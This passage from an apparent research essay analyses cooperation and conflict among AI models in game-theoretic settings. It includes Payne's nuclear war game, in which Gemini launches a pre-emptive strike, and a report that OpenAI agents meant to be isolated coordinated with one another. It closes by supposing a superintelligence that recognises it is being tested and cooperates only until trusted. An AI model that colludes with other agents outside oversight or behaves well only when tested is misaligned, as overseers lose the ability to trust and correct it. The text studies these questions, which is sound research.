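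Two of the most successful strategies punish each other even though both are meant to reward cooperation. Coalition takes from selfish players and from overly generous ones, because their generosity lets selfish players do well. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from anyone who exploits the generous. When Coalition and Chivalry meet, each takes everything on its turn as dictator, and both end up with about 40 per cent less value than if they had shared. Yet when Glass modelled populations of strategies, the population dominated by Chivalry's allies was only about 0.3 per cent worse off than the one dominated by Coalition's.

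Glass suggests that first contact between civilisations could fail because two enforcers of nearly the same moral code each see the other as a violator. This is close to the problem of incompatible demands. Two superintelligences might rate each other's worlds very highly and understand each other perfectly but still fight over how to treat a third party. The harm is largest when players can only share equally or take everything. Glass estimates that letting players punish by degrees instead would reduce the harm from such disagreements by more than 90%.

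The referee also makes cooperation easier. When Mirror meets its own copy, each will share if the other will, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with their rules. The referee chose sharing because it judged the strategy cooperative in spirit. Two FairBots reach the same result by proof, but superintelligences with vaguer principles would have no referee to choose between the two outcomes unless they agreed on one.

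Glass argues that the selfish play in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues may arise partly because models can't see each other's strategies. To test this, researchers could show the same models each other's written strategies before a single round and let them decide for themselves.

### Distrust in a game and between superintelligences

The forecasts in Payne's game come closest to a direct measure of distrust. Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression by 55 points on average, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. Claude's forecasts had almost no bias. In one scenario, each side received intelligence reports that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Playing against GPT-5.2, Gemini concluded that it was losing its chance to strike first and started an all-out war on turn 4. In a game against Gemini, Claude doubted the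 same reports and began by returning its forces to their original positions. Gemini then held back too. Claude later used the calm to build up its strength, and won.

These two games are consistent with the idea that fear of attack can cause an attack and that one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back. Gemini lost after it held back, which shows why an agent might be afraid to do so. But Payne wrote both the fear and the advantage of striking first into the scenario, and neither game tested whether a difference in final goals would have produced them.

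A better test would vary goals and distrust separately. Researchers could have models play the strike-or-wait game for points, add part of the rival's score to each model's own, and tell the models how often their rivals attack. If rivals attack 50 per cent of the time, with a first-strike advantage of 0.2 and a loss of 0.1 from war, a model that values its rival's success at 0.6 should strike, while one that values it at 0.9 should wait. If rivals attack only 10 per cent of the time, both should wait. If models struck no matter how much of the rival's score was added to their own, that would suggest that something other than the difference in goals was causing them to strike.

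Even a clear result would apply only to goals that researchers had assigned for the length of a game. A model that loses all its territory loses nothing it could use afterwards, whereas a defeated superintelligence might lose the chance to get anything it wanted for billions of years. Behaviour outside a set game is somewhat less artificial. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another cooperated widely, began to sign their messages and sometimes came into conflict.

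The models in these experiments were also trained on much of the same human writing, including a great deal about the Cold War and the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognise a game and play it as people have described it. A superintelligence could also recognise that it was being tested. If its developers or rivals were using the game to decide how far to trust it, it would have reason to cooperate, whatever it planned to do later.
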